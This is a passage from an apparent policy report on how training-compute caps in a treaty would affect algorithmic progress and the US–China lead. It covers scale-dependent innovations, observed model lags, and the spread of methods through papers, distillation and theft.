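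Part of the break could also be an artefact. Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence*, notes that OpenAI changed how its software splits text into fragments between GPT-4 and GPT-4o, and that the curve may not be corrected for this. Longer fragments are harder to predict, so an uncorrected change would hide some of the earlier progress and make the later fall look more abrupt. The philosopher Toby Ord suspects that the curve's shape comes from the measurement. Mowshowitz doubts this, but adds that OpenAI admits it has only a small amount of unseen text for the test.

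Short data series are easy to misread. When Ho and colleagues tested their method for detecting accelerations on simulated benchmark data that contained none, it falsely detected one 38 percent of the time on average.

Loss also doesn't measure anything that happens after pretraining. On OpenAI's curve, GPT-5.2 is barely ahead of GPT-4, which is almost three years older. *The Case Against a Single AI Speed Limit* (Lorica, 2026) reports that GPT-4o and o3 have roughly the same loss but capability scores of 127 and 149. Much of that gain came from reinforcement learning.

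In *At fixed perplexity, open weight models improve*, Ivanov found that among open-weight reasoning models with the same loss, ECI scores rose 52 percent as fast as they did at the open-weight frontier (95 percent interval 35 to 75). Roughly half of the progress in these models would therefore not have shown up in a loss curve. Ivanov is unsure whether the result holds for closed laboratories. The result is relevant to proposals to use loss as a treaty limit, and it also means that a flat loss curve is weak evidence that g is low.

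The opposite mismatch appeared in 2026, when OpenAI's loss broke from its trend but the broad capability indices stayed on theirs. Techkoll's *METR föreslår förklaring till glappet mellan Open AI:s perplexitet och kapacitetsmåtten* (2026) reports that on 5 December METR researchers suggested an explanation, that models differ in how well they use additional output when answering. This is still a hypothesis. The loss data are good evidence that OpenAI's pretraining improved unusually fast in 2026, but much weaker evidence that the overall rate of algorithmic progress changed by a similar factor.

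### Compute that outsiders have to guess

On 4 December Kaplan, Anthropic's chief science officer, responded with the company's loss curve. In *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* (Kaplan, 2026), he also stated that algorithmic progress has dominated the growth of model capabilities in recent years. Anthropic used less than 10^26 FLOP for most of the Claude models it released in 2026, including some that advanced the frontier. Kaplan wrote that public estimates of their training compute have typically been too high.

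Outside assessments disagree about how much compute matters. *My picture of the present in AI* attributes perhaps 60 or 80 percent of overall AI progress to algorithms, which is close to Kaplan's position. *Is there "Secret Sauce" in Large Language Model Development?* (2026), a statistical study, reaches nearly the opposite conclusion. It finds that frontier compute grew almost 5,000-fold, while improvements shared across the industry raised efficiency only 7.5-fold. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* likewise reports that training compute for the most compute-intensive models is growing about 5-fold a year, and that the largest runs probably exceed 10^26 FLOP.

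Some of the disagreement may come from errors in the compute figures. When a developer does not disclose its compute, outsiders estimate it, and an error in the estimate distorts the calculated rate of progress. Suppose their estimate is correct for one model but three times too high for an equally capable model two years later. If they calculate 6-fold yearly progress, the true rate is 6 × √3, or about 10-fold. If Kaplan's remark holds for other developers too, the published frontier rates are more likely too low than too high.

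Kaplan can see figures that outsiders cannot, but he speaks for one company, and a model with a small final training run may still have taken a lot of compute to develop. He still calls compute "perhaps the most important resource" for AI research. The usual estimates of F leave out failed experiments, the search for a good recipe and the older models that generated training data. MIRI's study also leaves out most post-training compute. A follower that knew only the size of the leader's final run would therefore underestimate the compute needed to develop a comparable model.

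### Data and method in one number

The term b combines better data with better training methods, and the two can't be separated in most datasets of released models. Patel and Han (2026) separated them by experiment in *Pretraining progress is mostly coming from data*. They trained small models on combinations of public model recipes and public text collections from 2019 to 2025, then compared the results on ten fairly easy benchmarks. At 10^19 FLOP, better data cut the compute requirement 12-fold and better recipes cut it 3.7-fold. The two effects were mostly independent, so multiplying them gives a 44-fold reduction over six years, or about 1.9-fold a year.

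That is slower than any central estimate in the table. The experiment covers only published pretraining methods and data, and its runs are about ten million times smaller than a frontier run. Patel and Han warn that careful data selection may matter less for larger models, which can train on a good deal of poor text without much harm. They also think that many method improvements mattered mainly because they made larger runs possible, a benefit that a small experiment can hardly measure. So the 12-to-3.7 split should not go directly into a forecast for two superpowers.

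### From industry averages to a single project

A trend fitted to the best models of each year combines models from different companies. *nostalgebraist's Shortform* separates the companies and finds that OpenAI's ECI trend became about twice as steep in 2024, when reasoning models arrived, while Anthropic's did so only in late 2025. The 2024 change looked like an acceleration of the whole industry because OpenAI was leading it at the time. Anthropic may have applied the same advance a year later. A national average would also hide such differences between companies, which matter because a government that decided to break out would probably rely on its best laboratory.

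According to *Is there "Secret Sauce" in Large Language Model Development?*, some developers need up to 61 times as much compute as others to reach the same capability. At 6-fold yearly progress, that gap equals 2.3 years of improvement. The figure compares extremes, so the gap between the strongest American and Chinese laboratories is presumably much smaller. Still, part of the advantage appears to be proprietary, which would slow its spread to rivals.

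Released models are also a late and selective record of progress. Companies choose what to sell and when, and a secret project would release nothing. Progress can also come in jumps. *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI* (2025) finds that the size of the gains depends strongly on the scale of training. If a secret project found a method as important as the transformer, its efficiency would rise at once, while the trend in public models would stay the same until the method leaked or someone else found it.

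## Experiments on which advances need large compute

Trends in released models show that training has become much more efficient, but they don't show whether this would have happened with fewer chips. A chip cap could slow the discovery of better methods. It could also make a state's existing methods less useful, if they help only in large runs. Researchers can test both possibilities with experiments that change one part of a training recipe and keep the rest the same.

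### Removing one innovation at a time

In an ablation experiment, researchers remove or replace one part of a system and measure how much worse the system gets. Suppose a model with every modern component reaches a certain loss after 10^17 FLOP. When researchers swap one component for its older counterpart and train again, the model needs 1.5 × 10^17 FLOP to reach the same loss, so the component's compute multiplier is 1.5. They repeat the comparison with larger models. If the multiplier stays at 1.5, the innovation is equally useful at every scale. If it rises to 2 and then 3, it is a scale-dependent innovation, and anyone who tested it only on the smallest model would underrate it.

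Gundlach, Fogelson and colleagues at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology ran such tests for *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI*. Most of the components they reverted had multipliers below 2. The gains also overlapped, so all the tested changes together cut the compute requirement 7.9-fold, not the 21.7-fold predicted by multiplying the separate gains. Patel and Han found a similar shortfall. Their separate gains from data and recipes multiply to 44-fold over six years, but directly comparing the 2019 combination with the 2025 one gave 1.57-fold a year, or about 15-fold in total. An intelligence service that obtained a list of the leader's secret methods and their multipliers would overstate the leader's advantage if it multiplied them together.

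### Two changes that grew with scale

Before the transformer, the leading language models were LSTMs (long short-term memory networks), which read a text in order and carry forward a running summary. A transformer processes all the fragments of a text at once and relates each to the others. Gundlach and colleagues trained both designs at a range of sizes, up to 29 million parameters for the transformers, and fitted the equation

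L − 1.9 = a/F^b,

where L is the loss, F is the training compute and 1.9 is the part of the loss that no model can remove. The exponent b was 0.093 for modern transformers and 0.067 for LSTMs.

Those exponents determine how fast the multiplier grows. If a transformer with compute F matches an LSTM with compute mF, then F^0.093 is proportional to (mF)^0.067, so m grows in proportion to F^0.39. Each tenfold increase in the transformer's compute multiplies its advantage by about 2.4. For a transformer with its post-2017 components reverted, b was 0.089. By the same algebra, the advantage from those components grows by only about 11 percent per tenfold increase in compute, which the team treats as no real dependence on scale.

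The other scale-dependent change corrected a rule of thumb for dividing training compute between a larger network and more text. In 2020 a team led by Jared Kaplan recommended spending most of any increase in compute on the network. With ten times the compute, a developer would use 5.4 times as many parameters but only 1.9 times as much text. In 2022 a DeepMind team found, with a model called Chinchilla, that both should grow about equally. The formula in *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI* gives this correction a benefit of about 1.2-fold for a run of 10^20 FLOP, 3.4-fold at 10^22 and 18-fold at 10^24.

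The team then extrapolated every change to 1.3 × 10^22 FLOP, its figure for typical notable models of 2023. Because the multipliers compound, it calculated each change's share from their logarithms.

| Change | Multiplier at 1.3 × 10^22 FLOP | Share of the logarithmic gain |
|---|---|---|
| LSTM to transformer | 352 | 72% |
| Rebalancing of parameters and text | 3.7 | 16% |
| All other changes tested or estimated | 2.6 | 12% |
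| Total | About 3,360 | 100% |

The two scale-dependent changes make up 88 percent of the total. At 10^16 FLOP, the whole decade of progress may have raised efficiency only about 20-fold. Forethought's *Notes on Implications of Scale-Dependent Algorithms*, using figures from an earlier version of the paper, estimates that efficiency doubled about every 7 months between 2017 and 2025 as compute grew, but would have doubled only every 13 months with compute held at 10^18 FLOP. Almost all of that slower progress came from the transformer.

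The headline figures extrapolate from LSTM runs that used less than 10^17 FLOP to runs over 100,000 times larger. Ho, writing for Epoch AI, called this extrapolation heroic and noted that the dependence on scale might change with scale. When Gundlach and colleagues varied the gap between the two exponents by a quarter in either direction, keeping the measured loss at 10^16 FLOP fixed, the total ranged from 485-fold to almost 36,000-fold. They also concede that few people have studied how best to scale LSTMs, so better settings might shrink the transformer's lead. The 88 percent figure is much less certain than it looks, although the two changes accounted for most of the gain in every variant the team tried.

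### The choice of reference model

When multipliers depend on scale, the measured rate of progress depends on which old method is used for comparison. *The nature of LLM algorithmic progress (v2)*, in its 2026 version, gives a hypothetical example in which the field switched from LSTMs to transformers in 2018 and then trained ever larger transformers without inventing anything else. If the transformer's advantage over an LSTM grew tenfold by 2025, a statistical study could report that algorithms had improved tenfold during years when nobody improved them.

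Gundlach and colleagues give a similar example with mixture-of-experts models, which contain many sub-networks and run only a few of them for each fragment of text. A series of ever larger models of this kind improves by about 63 percent a year when measured against LSTMs, but not at all when measured against ordinary transformers, because the team assumes a constant twofold advantage over them. That assumption is doubtful. Forethought cites two studies in which the advantage grew with compute. One found a sevenfold advantage at 10^22 FLOP, and the other found a 20-fold advantage at 10^20 FLOP.

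When two states have equal chips, the leader's methods are best compared with the follower's current recipe. The United States and China both have transformers and know the Chinchilla correction, so the largest gains of the past decade give neither an advantage now. Comparison with an old baseline can even show a lead in methods where none exists. If an American laboratory trains the same recipe as a Chinese one but uses ten times the compute, its measured gain over an LSTM will be 2.4 times as large. That difference comes from chips, and an equal cap would remove it.

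Whitfill and colleagues provide some of the little direct evidence on how two countries' training recipes scale. They compared Meta's Llama 3.1 models with Alibaba's Qwen 2.5 models by the estimated length of the software tasks each model could complete. Task length rose with training compute at a similar rate in both families. A single slope accounted for 91 percent of the variation within the groups they compared, and 95 percent after a correction for how each developer had balanced parameters and training text. Equal slopes imply a constant multiplier between the recipes, so neither had much of an advantage that grew with scale. The comparison covers only two model families, both from 2024, and is weak evidence about secret methods in use today.

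### Small models at two sizes

In *Rethinking LLM Advancement* (2025), Sanderson, Foley and colleagues sorted innovations into compute-independent ones, which help at every scale, and compute-dependent ones, which bring most of their benefit in large runs. They tested five innovations on nanoGPT, a small public reimplementation of OpenAI's GPT-2. Each model trained for 50,000 steps. If a modified model reached the unmodified model's final loss after 25,000 steps, its multiplier was 2.

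| Method | What it changes | About 50 million parameters | About 110 million parameters |
|---|---|---|---|
| Layer normalisation | Rescales values inside the network to steady training | 1.84 | 1.42 |
| Rotary position embeddings | Represent the order of words | 1.87 | 1.35 |
| FlashAttention | Moves data more efficiently within the chip | 1.06 | 1.00 |
| These three together | | 3.48 | 1.80 |
| Multi-query attention | Saves memory by sharing calculations | 0.67 | 0.93 |
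| Sparse attention | Compares each fragment with only some of the others | 0.52 | 0.96 |

The often-quoted 3.5-fold gain comes from the smaller model alone. The gain fell to 1.8-fold in a model roughly twice the size, which raises doubts about the label "compute-independent". If that decline continued, some advantages that a state found using a few chips would help little in a frontier training run.

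Multi-query and sparse attention made the smaller model train less efficiently and were roughly neutral in the larger one. This fits the idea that some methods look bad until the model is big enough, but two sizes are too few to show how far the improvement would go. The larger-model figures also seem inconsistent with the team's definition of the multiplier, which should be at least 1 for any method that ends with a lower loss than the unmodified model, as both methods did. The improvement with size may therefore be bigger than the table suggests.

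Counting only FLOP misses some gains, such as the time saved by FlashAttention. It performs the same mathematical operation as standard attention, so its multiplier is about 1, yet it cut the larger model's training time from 484 minutes to 320. A state with a fixed number of chips and a deadline would value this speedup highly.

Progress at small scale can accumulate into large gains. *The nature of LLM algorithmic progress (v2)* considers nanochat, a public project that matches GPT-2's performance on reasoning and knowledge tests after three hours of training on 8 H100s. This training costs about 600 times less than GPT-2's did in 2019. A rough breakdown attributes sixfold of the reduction to cheaper hardware, eightfold to better data and 12.5-fold to better training methods and software. Excluding cheaper hardware, the gain is about 100-fold in seven years, or 1.9-fold a year, at a scale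 far below any proposed cap.

### What past discoveries cost

A method that is valuable only in large training runs can still take little compute to discover. Barnett (2025), in *Compute Requirements for Algorithmic Innovation in Frontier AI Models*, estimated the compute used to discover 36 innovations in the pretraining of Llama 3, DeepSeek-V3 and their predecessors. For each innovation, he added up the compute for every model that researchers reported training in the paper that introduced it, including ablations. He separately recorded the speed of the hardware they used.

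The transformer took about 4 × 10^19 FLOP. Its inventors used one machine with eight older Nvidia chips, which together were less than a tenth as fast as a single H100. Nine of the 36 innovations used almost no FLOP, usually because they were faster ways to do mathematically identical work and needed no full training run to prove their quality. Some of these still needed a lot of hardware. ZeRO, which spreads a model's memory over many chips, used the equivalent of about 50 H100s.

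Barnett then asked how many innovations would have been possible under a given compute limit. A cap of 8 H100s would have allowed about half of them, as would a cap on total operations equal to GPT-2's training compute. He therefore expects little slowdown from compute caps alone. He also thinks American export controls probably leave rival states enough hardware for this kind of research.

However, innovations are requiring more compute. Among those that used a meaningful number of operations, the total number of operations grew 2.5-fold a year (95 percent interval 1.9 to 3.4), and hardware speed grew 2.1-fold. If this continues, the typical innovation of 2028 will need about 1,000 H100s and 10^24 FLOP. Caps at those levels might then begin to restrict innovation.

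Even so, a state with 100,000 H100 equivalents, as in the breakout example, could perform 10^24 operations in under six hours at half speed. An equal cap that high would hardly restrict the search for new methods. A limit on the size of each run, such as the 10^24 ceiling in the Machine Intelligence Research Institute's draft, would restrict the search much more, because a state could not get around it by running longer or using more of its chips.

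Barnett's count gives a minor adjustment the same weight as the transformer, so half of the innovations may account for far more or far less than half of the gains. He also counts only the compute that successful papers reported, which leaves out failed experiments, earlier research, later confirmation at larger scale and work at closed laboratories. On the other hand, researchers with few chips would probably run smaller tests, abandon weak ideas sooner and look for different kinds of innovation.

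### Ideas that fail when models grow

The omission of later confirmation matters most. According to Epoch AI, Alex Paino, who helped pretrain OpenAI's GPT-4.5, has said that many innovations look good at small scale but disappoint at large scale. Forethought cites a study that found the same pattern in data filtering. Discarding poor text helped when compute was scarce, but filtering nothing worked best when there was enough compute. A laboratory that can do only small runs will adopt some methods that it should reject.

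It will also overlook some advances that it should adopt. One example is the Chinchilla correction, which brought little benefit until runs became very large and took many expensive runs to find. Epoch AI suggests that training a model as small as GPT-2 on human feedback, or to reason, would plausibly have been a waste of time. Reinforcement learning may therefore depend strongly on scale, since a model must sometimes succeed at a task before training can strengthen the successful behaviour. But nobody has published a curve of reinforcement learning's multiplier against compute, as Gundlach's team did for the transformer.

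Tom Davidson, a researcher on the economics of AI progress, objects that laboratories can extrapolate from small experiments. He notes that algorithmic progress did not slow as frontier-scale runs became rarer. Josephson, a co-author of the nanoGPT study, replied in a guest article for Epoch AI that a "small" experiment at a leading laboratory now uses dozens or hundreds of H100s. Researchers may be able to tell from runs of that size whether a method improves with scale, so they rarely need a frontier run.

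If Josephson is right, large discoveries need far fewer chips than a frontier model does, but many more than Barnett's 8. Two superpowers with equal caps would both have enough chips for such discoveries, but a small hidden group would not.

### Compute as the main input to research

Whitfill and colleagues approach the question with an economic model, the one behind the earlier estimate of how a cap would slow progress in the first year. It assumes that efficiency A improves at a speed proportional to

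A^(1−β) E^λ,

where E is the compute spent on experiments. The parameter β measures how much harder ideas become to find as A rises, and λ measures the return on more experiments. The growth rate of A eventually settles at λ/β times that of E. If experimental and training compute both grow half as fast, AI capability, in their case the length of software tasks that models can complete, also grows half as fast.

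The paper acknowledges that leaving out labour is contestable. When human researchers are added, using estimates for OpenAI, halving compute growth slows capability growth by about 45 percent instead of 50. If a complete cap held experimental compute fixed, the same estimates imply that efficiency growth would settle at about 35 percent a year. This calculation gives researchers about two thirds of the weight among the inputs, sets λ/β at 0.95 and has staff growing 1.6-fold a year.

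This model adds up all experimental compute, so a thousand small runs count the same as one run a thousand times larger. The evidence on scale-dependent innovations suggests the two are not interchangeable. A cap on the total number of chips may therefore harm research less than the model implies, as long as states are still allowed to run large experiments, while a limit on run size may harm it more.

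Recent progress also suggests that compute is not the whole explanation. Ho observed in 2026 that capabilities had improved over the previous year without much growth in training compute, and he thought better data explained this more easily than scale-dependent methods did. Kaplan credits most of the recent gains in Anthropic's models to algorithms.

### A lead that changes with the size of the run

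Suppose that the leader's threefold advantage in the breakout example comes from a single secret method and holds for runs of 10^26 FLOP, and that this advantage grows with compute as quickly as that of transformers over LSTMs. The multiplier would then fall to 1 in a run 17 times smaller, or about 6 × 10^24 FLOP. Under a ceiling of 10^24 FLOP, the leader would do better to use the follower's method. Inspectors who compared the two states' lawful models would find them equal, but the leader would regain its threefold advantage in a breakout run of 10^26 FLOP.

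This is an extreme case, because the transformer was the most important change of its period. If the two recipes scale alike, as Llama 3.1 and Qwen 2.5 roughly did, the multiplier stays at 3 under the ceiling, and inspectors could in principle see it.

A leader that had made large runs before the agreement would also know which methods had worked in them. The follower would have to guess or use part of its breakout to find out. Either state would risk wasting months if it used a method invented under the ceiling in a run a hundred times larger than the agreement allowed.

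Forethought concludes that if most progress depends on larger training runs, a treaty that caps run size would hold back capability for longer than the usual estimates suggest, and the case for also banning research is weaker. If permitted runs keep growing, a research ban becomes less effective because the best methods become too obvious to miss, just as even a clumsily implemented transformer would easily beat an LSTM today.

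A lead could still grow under a ceiling on training compute. Patel and Han measured their large gains from better data in runs of no more than 10^19 FLOP, a thousandth of the level at which the draft agreement begins to monitor training. A state with better researchers could keep making such gains, and its rival would see them only if that state published or sold the resulting models.

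## Observed lags between American and Chinese models

A lag is the time between one country's best model reaching a level of capability and the other country's best model matching it. Lags are the most direct public evidence of how long a lead lasts, but published figures range from two months to more than a year.

The latest estimate of the lag is about three months. *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?* (Raschka, 2026) compares open-weight models, whose trained parameters anyone can download, with closed models on an index from the testing firm Artificial Analysis. For each major open-weight model, it finds the first day a publicly available closed model had scored as high. On 3 December the strongest open-weight model was Kimi K3.1 Pro, from the Chinese company Moonshot, with a score of 337. Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.1 had reached that score 93 days earlier, and the leader, Claude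 Fable 5.2, was at 368. The best American open-weight model, Amazon's Ergo, was 177 days behind.

The lag also depends on when it is measured. Moonshot launched Kimi K3.1 Pro on 23 October and promised the weights for 4 November (Franzen, 2026, *Moonshot's Kimi K3.1 Pro flirts with open weights leadership*). The model was 52 days behind at launch, 64 when the weights came out and 93 a month later, although it had not changed. A follower's lag grows by a day every day until its next release, so figures taken at release are lower than averages over time.

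### Why estimates range from two months to eight

Epoch AI found that Chinese models lagged American ones by an average of seven months from 2023 to the end of 2025. For each day in that period, it took the best Chinese model's score on its capability index, the ECI, and measured the time since the leading American model last scored no higher, treating scores within one point as equal. The lag ranged from four months to 14, with the longest in May 2024, when a Chinese model first passed GPT-4.

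A later comparison by Epoch AI covers open-weight and closed models from January to May 2026. It measures nearly the same thing as the earlier comparison, because almost all leading Chinese models are open-weight. Epoch AI found an average lag of four months, counting an open model as having caught up unless the closed one was significantly better. The lag was six months if the open model's estimated score had to be strictly higher. Mozilla's *The State of Open Source AI* (2026) found a lag of 4.4 months, based on the length of the software tasks that models can complete.

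US government testers have found longer lags. The Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI, 2026) placed DeepSeek V4 Pro about eight months behind the American frontier in April. CAISI's statistical method resembles the ECI's, but its tests include some that developers cannot see in advance. The same model was about two months behind on the benchmarks DeepSeek chose.

Results on individual tests explain much of the disagreement. DeepSeek V4 Pro solved 97 percent of the problems in one mathematics benchmark, and GPT-5.5 solved 100 percent. On PortBench, an unpublished CAISI test in which models rewrite programs in another programming language, DeepSeek scored 44 percent and GPT-5.5 scored 78 percent. *How far behind are open models?* finds the same pattern across 17 benchmarks, with open models lagging by four to six months on public tests and eight to ten months on private ones. Epoch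 AI suspects that open-weight developers tune their models to public tests more aggressively.

CAISI has an institutional interest in the result, since NIST, its parent agency, describes CAISI as part of the effort to secure American leadership in AI. However, it committed to its benchmarks before seeing the scores, and its results don't always show a long lag. CAISI's *Assessment of Z.ai's GLM-5.2* (2026) found that this Chinese model, released in June 2026, matched GPT-5.2, released six months earlier, and that in cyberattack skills it matched Claude Opus 4.6, released four months earlier.

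| Source | Models compared | Lag |
|---|---|---|
| Epoch AI | Best American and Chinese models, 2023–2025 | 7 months on average |
| Epoch AI | Best closed and open-weight models, January–May 2026 | 4 months on average, 6 on the stricter test |
| CAISI | DeepSeek V4 Pro, April 2026 | 8 months |
| CAISI | GLM-5.2, June 2026 | 6 months overall, 4 in cyber skills |
| Mozilla | Closed and open-weight models, September 2026 | 4.4 months |
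| Raschka | Kimi K3.1 Pro, 3 December 2026 | 3 months |

Commentators were quick to claim more for Moonshot's earlier Kimi K3, released on 16 July 2026, than the evidence supported. *China just erased America's AI lead* (Axios, 2026) contrasted the model with earlier estimates of a six to 12 month American lead, and *Moonshot AI’s Kimi K3 model reduces AI gap with U.S* (Flanders-China) cites an American analyst, Ryan Fedasiuk, who wrote that China had caught up. Kimi K3 beat GPT-5.6 Sol on 19 of the 35 benchmarks on Moonshot's own list and Claude Fable 5 on 12, according to *Have Chinese AI Models Caught Up to the US Frontier?* (scaling01, 2026).

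A week after the launch, the British and American testing institutes published less favorable results in *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026). The model completed an average of 17 of the 32 steps in a simulated network attack, while the best American models completed 28.5. It never achieved the most serious kind of browser exploit in 41 tasks, while the best models did so in 20 of them. For an agreement that forbids a specific dangerous capability, the lag in that capability matters more than the general lag.

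Sources also disagree on whether the lag is shrinking. The Decoder reports that Britain's AI Security Institute puts open models four to seven months behind, compared with six to ten at the start of 2025. *How far behind is open-source AI?*, by yaroslavvb, also shows the lag falling, from almost ten months to between two and three and a half. But *How far behind are open models?* finds that it has grown since January 2025. Part of the conflict comes from the starting points. The lag of almost ten months is for DeepSeek-V3, released in December 2024, while the low point in the series that shows growth is for DeepSeek-R1, released less than four weeks later.

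### Separating chips from methods

A model may be seven months behind because its developer knows less, had fewer chips, or both. If both countries were capped at the same number of chips, only the difference in knowledge would remain.

To separate them, let G be the yearly growth of effective compute at the frontier and L the lag in years. The follower's model then has G^L times less effective compute behind it than the leader's. This factor is the ratio M of the two states' physical compute multiplied by the ratio R of their efficiencies, so

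R = G^L / M.

If methods improve 6-fold a year and the compute used in the largest training runs grows 5-fold a year, as discussed above, G is 30. A seven-month lag then means a 7.3-fold difference in effective compute.

| Leader's training compute relative to the follower's (M) | Leader's efficiency relative to the follower's (R) |
|---|---|
| 1 | 7.3 |
| 2.6 | 2.8 |
| 7.3 | 1.0 |
| 17 | 0.4 |

In the second row, the follower trains with as much compute as the leader used seven months earlier. This is the only case where the lag in methods equals the lag in capability. With a larger difference in chips, the follower may have equal or better methods and still be behind.

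The last row is roughly what public estimates imply for 2025. Epoch AI lists GPT-5's training compute at 6.6 × 10^25 FLOP and that of DeepSeek-V3.2-Exp, which appeared seven weeks later, at 3.8 × 10^24, a ratio of 17. If DeepSeek was seven months behind, its methods were more than twice as efficient as OpenAI's. This estimate is uncertain because Epoch AI marks the GPT-5 figure as speculative. If the true figure were a fifth as large, OpenAI's methods would have been twice as efficient as DeepSeek's. DeepSeek may also have trained on text from stronger models, and its total excludes the compute used to train them.

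Comparing models with equal training compute avoids part of this problem. Alibaba's Qwen3-235B-Thinking and OpenAI's open-weight gpt-oss-120b came out 11 days apart in the summer of 2025, and their training compute is estimated at 4.8 and 4.9 × 10^24 FLOP. The Chinese model scored 145.3 on the ECI and the American one 139.6. According to Epoch AI, frontier scores have risen 14 points a year since the first reasoning models, so the Chinese model was ahead by almost five months of progress. But OpenAI had little reason to put its best secrets into a model it was giving away, and both scores have wide error margins.

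So the 2025 record does not show that American laboratories had much better methods at equal compute, and it is compatible with a lead that came mostly from chips. Epoch AI lists no training compute for most of the leading models of spring 2026, which makes the calculation hard to repeat for the current quarter.

### What crosses a border, and how quickly

A laboratory can learn an idea, and sometimes a full recipe, from a paper on the day it is published. The delay comes from testing the idea and may also include waiting for the laboratory's next large training run. Earlier in 2026 Moonshot published a paper, open to any American laboratory, on a new way of connecting a network's layers. The method matched the standard design with 20 percent less training compute, a multiplier of 1.25, and Moonshot then used it in Kimi K3.

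Releasing a model's weights lets others use its capabilities without knowing how to train such a model, provided they have the chips to run it. Microsoft, for example, offered DeepSeek-R1 on its cloud service nine days after the model's release. The weights alone reveal the network's architecture but not the training data or procedure.

In distillation, a developer sends a large number of prompts to a stronger model and trains its own model on the answers. This transfers some of the stronger model's ability, but not the method that produced it. In the R1 paper, DeepSeek reported fine-tuning a 32-billion-parameter Qwen model on about 800,000 examples, most of them written by R1. The fine-tuned model solved 72.6 percent of the problems in a mathematics competition, compared with 47 percent when DeepSeek applied reinforcement learning directly to the same base model.

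Distillation can begin as soon as a model is on sale. In February 2026 Anthropic accused the Chinese companies DeepSeek, Moonshot and MiniMax of using about 24,000 fraudulent accounts for more than 16 million exchanges with Claude. Anthropic said MiniMax redirected nearly half of its traffic to a new Claude model within 24 hours of the model's release. The White House science adviser, Michael Kratsios, later accused Moonshot of distilling Anthropic's models, and according to The Decoder, Kimi K3's weak cyber results fit the accusation. That is plausible, since a distilled model should be weakest where the original refuses to answer, but Moonshot may instead have trained less on cyber tasks.

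A follower that relies on distillation may look closer to the leader than it is. Its model is trained on the leader's outputs, but its researchers may not know how to produce the next improvement, so the lag in methods can be longer than the lag in capability.

Researchers who change employers bring knowledge that papers leave out, such as which experiments failed and how to rescue a large training run. Yao Shunyu, who had worked on AI agents at OpenAI, became chief AI scientist at Tencent in December 2025. A new hire can warn colleagues about an approach that doesn't work in the first week, but rebuilding a whole training system takes a team and probably many months.

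Theft can transfer anything from a design document to a complete model. In January 2026 an American jury convicted Linwei Ding, a former Google engineer, of stealing files on the company's AI chips and the software that runs them in large clusters. He copied the files in 2022 and 2023, long before the public learned the details. Stolen model weights would transfer capability much faster than this kind of infrastructure know-how, because a thief could copy them in hours or days and use them at once. How often such theft happens is unknown, since successful thieves have no reason to disclose it.

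### From o1 to DeepSeek-R1

Sometimes the most valuable thing one country learns from another is that a method works. On 12 September 2024 OpenAI released o1-preview and o1-mini, the first reasoning models, which write out a long chain of intermediate steps before they answer. OpenAI disclosed that it had used reinforcement learning and showed that accuracy rose with more training and with more time spent reasoning before each answer. It kept the details of its training method secret and hid the raw reasoning from users, partly to stop competitors from copying it.

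DeepSeek showed a preview of its reasoning model on 20 November, 69 days after o1-preview. The full DeepSeek-R1 followed on 20 January 2025, with open weights and a paper describing its training. Raschka's index puts it 130 days behind, counting from o1-preview. On the ECI it scored 139.3, above o1-mini's 136.6 but below the full o1's 142.7. OpenAI had opened the full o1 to developers only in December.

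DeepSeek had published its reinforcement-learning algorithm in February 2024 and finished a strong base model, V3, in December, so the 130 days do not measure how long it takes to invent a reasoning model from nothing. Perhaps the main thing DeepSeek lacked was the confidence to commit compute to this approach. OpenAI suspected DeepSeek of distilling its models. DeepSeek later said that it had not deliberately trained on OpenAI's outputs, but that web pages in its pretraining data contained many answers generated by OpenAI's models. DeepSeek's progress therefore reflects both rediscovery and an unknown amount of copying.

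The American company Anthropic released its first reasoning model, Claude 3.7 Sonnet, on 24 February 2025, five weeks after R1, so a national border was not obviously the main obstacle. Once DeepSeek had published its method, others replicated it much faster than when only the result was known. Within days, a group at Berkeley reproduced the basic effect in a small model, on a number puzzle, for about $30 of computing.

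### DeepSeek-V3 and the return flow

DeepSeek-V3 made Chinese methods available to American developers. Its designers had to economise on restricted chips, and its December 2024 technical report explained how. The network has 671 billion parameters but uses only 37 billion for each fragment of text. It does much of its arithmetic in a faster 8-bit format, and it compresses the intermediate results it must keep in memory while writing, using a method DeepSeek had introduced in May 2024. In February 2025 DeepSeek also published much of the software, so that others did not have to rebuild it from the description.

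Meta released Llama 4 on 5 April 2025, 100 days after V3. It was the first Llama generation to use a mixture of experts, and like DeepSeek's design it included one sub-network that processes every fragment of text. Meta also used 8-bit arithmetic in training. The timing doesn't prove that Meta copied DeepSeek, because researchers at Google had developed mixture-of-experts language models years earlier and Meta must have chosen some of the design before V3 appeared. Either way, DeepSeek had improved on ideas that came from America, and those improvements were now reaching American developers.

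Meta had the ideas but did not match DeepSeek's result. Llama 4 Maverick scored 132.7 on the ECI, while DeepSeek's March 2025 update of V3 scored 136.5. Maverick used about a third less compute, which explains some of the difference. The rest may come from data and from choices that neither company wrote down. If so, other developers gain less from a public recipe than its multiplier suggests.

### What slows the spread

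American laboratories now publish far less than they did when the transformer appeared. Epoch AI's national comparison lists training compute as unknown for most closed American models of 2025, but gives confident or likely estimates for many DeepSeek, Qwen and Kimi models. American laboratories can therefore read most of their Chinese rivals' recipes while revealing few of their own. This should lengthen the American lead, and it means that Chinese models draw less on American papers than they did a few years ago.

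Companies have also tightened their internal security. The Financial Times reported in July 2025 that, after DeepSeek's success, OpenAI limited access to sensitive algorithms to the staff working on them. Such rules slow theft and make departing employees less useful to rivals, but they also slow the company's own research. They don't stop distillation, which requires only access to the finished model.

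The measures of 2026 target distillation more directly. Companies can block suspicious accounts, hide a model's reasoning or refuse requests that appear to be collecting training data. Ahmed (2026), in *Beijing’s AI ambitions are under threat as models may fall behind*, reported on 27 November that Chinese models might fall up to nine months behind under the combined pressure of chip controls and the distillation crackdown. If that happens, the larger lag alone will not show how much of it comes from lost access to chips, which an equal cap on chips would restore, and how much from lost access to models, which it would not.

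Some advantages may hardly spread at all. Interconnects' *My bets on open models, mid-2026* (2026) predicts that closed laboratories will gain from training directly on their users' feedback. A rival could learn the method from a description and still lack the users who provide that feedback.

Unreleased models are the largest gap in the evidence. Raschka warns that laboratories may have privately reached the measured scores earlier, and Epoch AI notes that closed developers hold back some of their most capable models for safety or commercial reasons. If an American laboratory uses a model internally for three months before selling it, and a Chinese laboratory releases its model immediately, a measured lag of three months is actually a lag of six. Chinese companies may also have unreleased models, but outsiders can't measure how long either country's developers hold models back. A secret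 government project would start from the developers' internal models.

### From months to a multiplier

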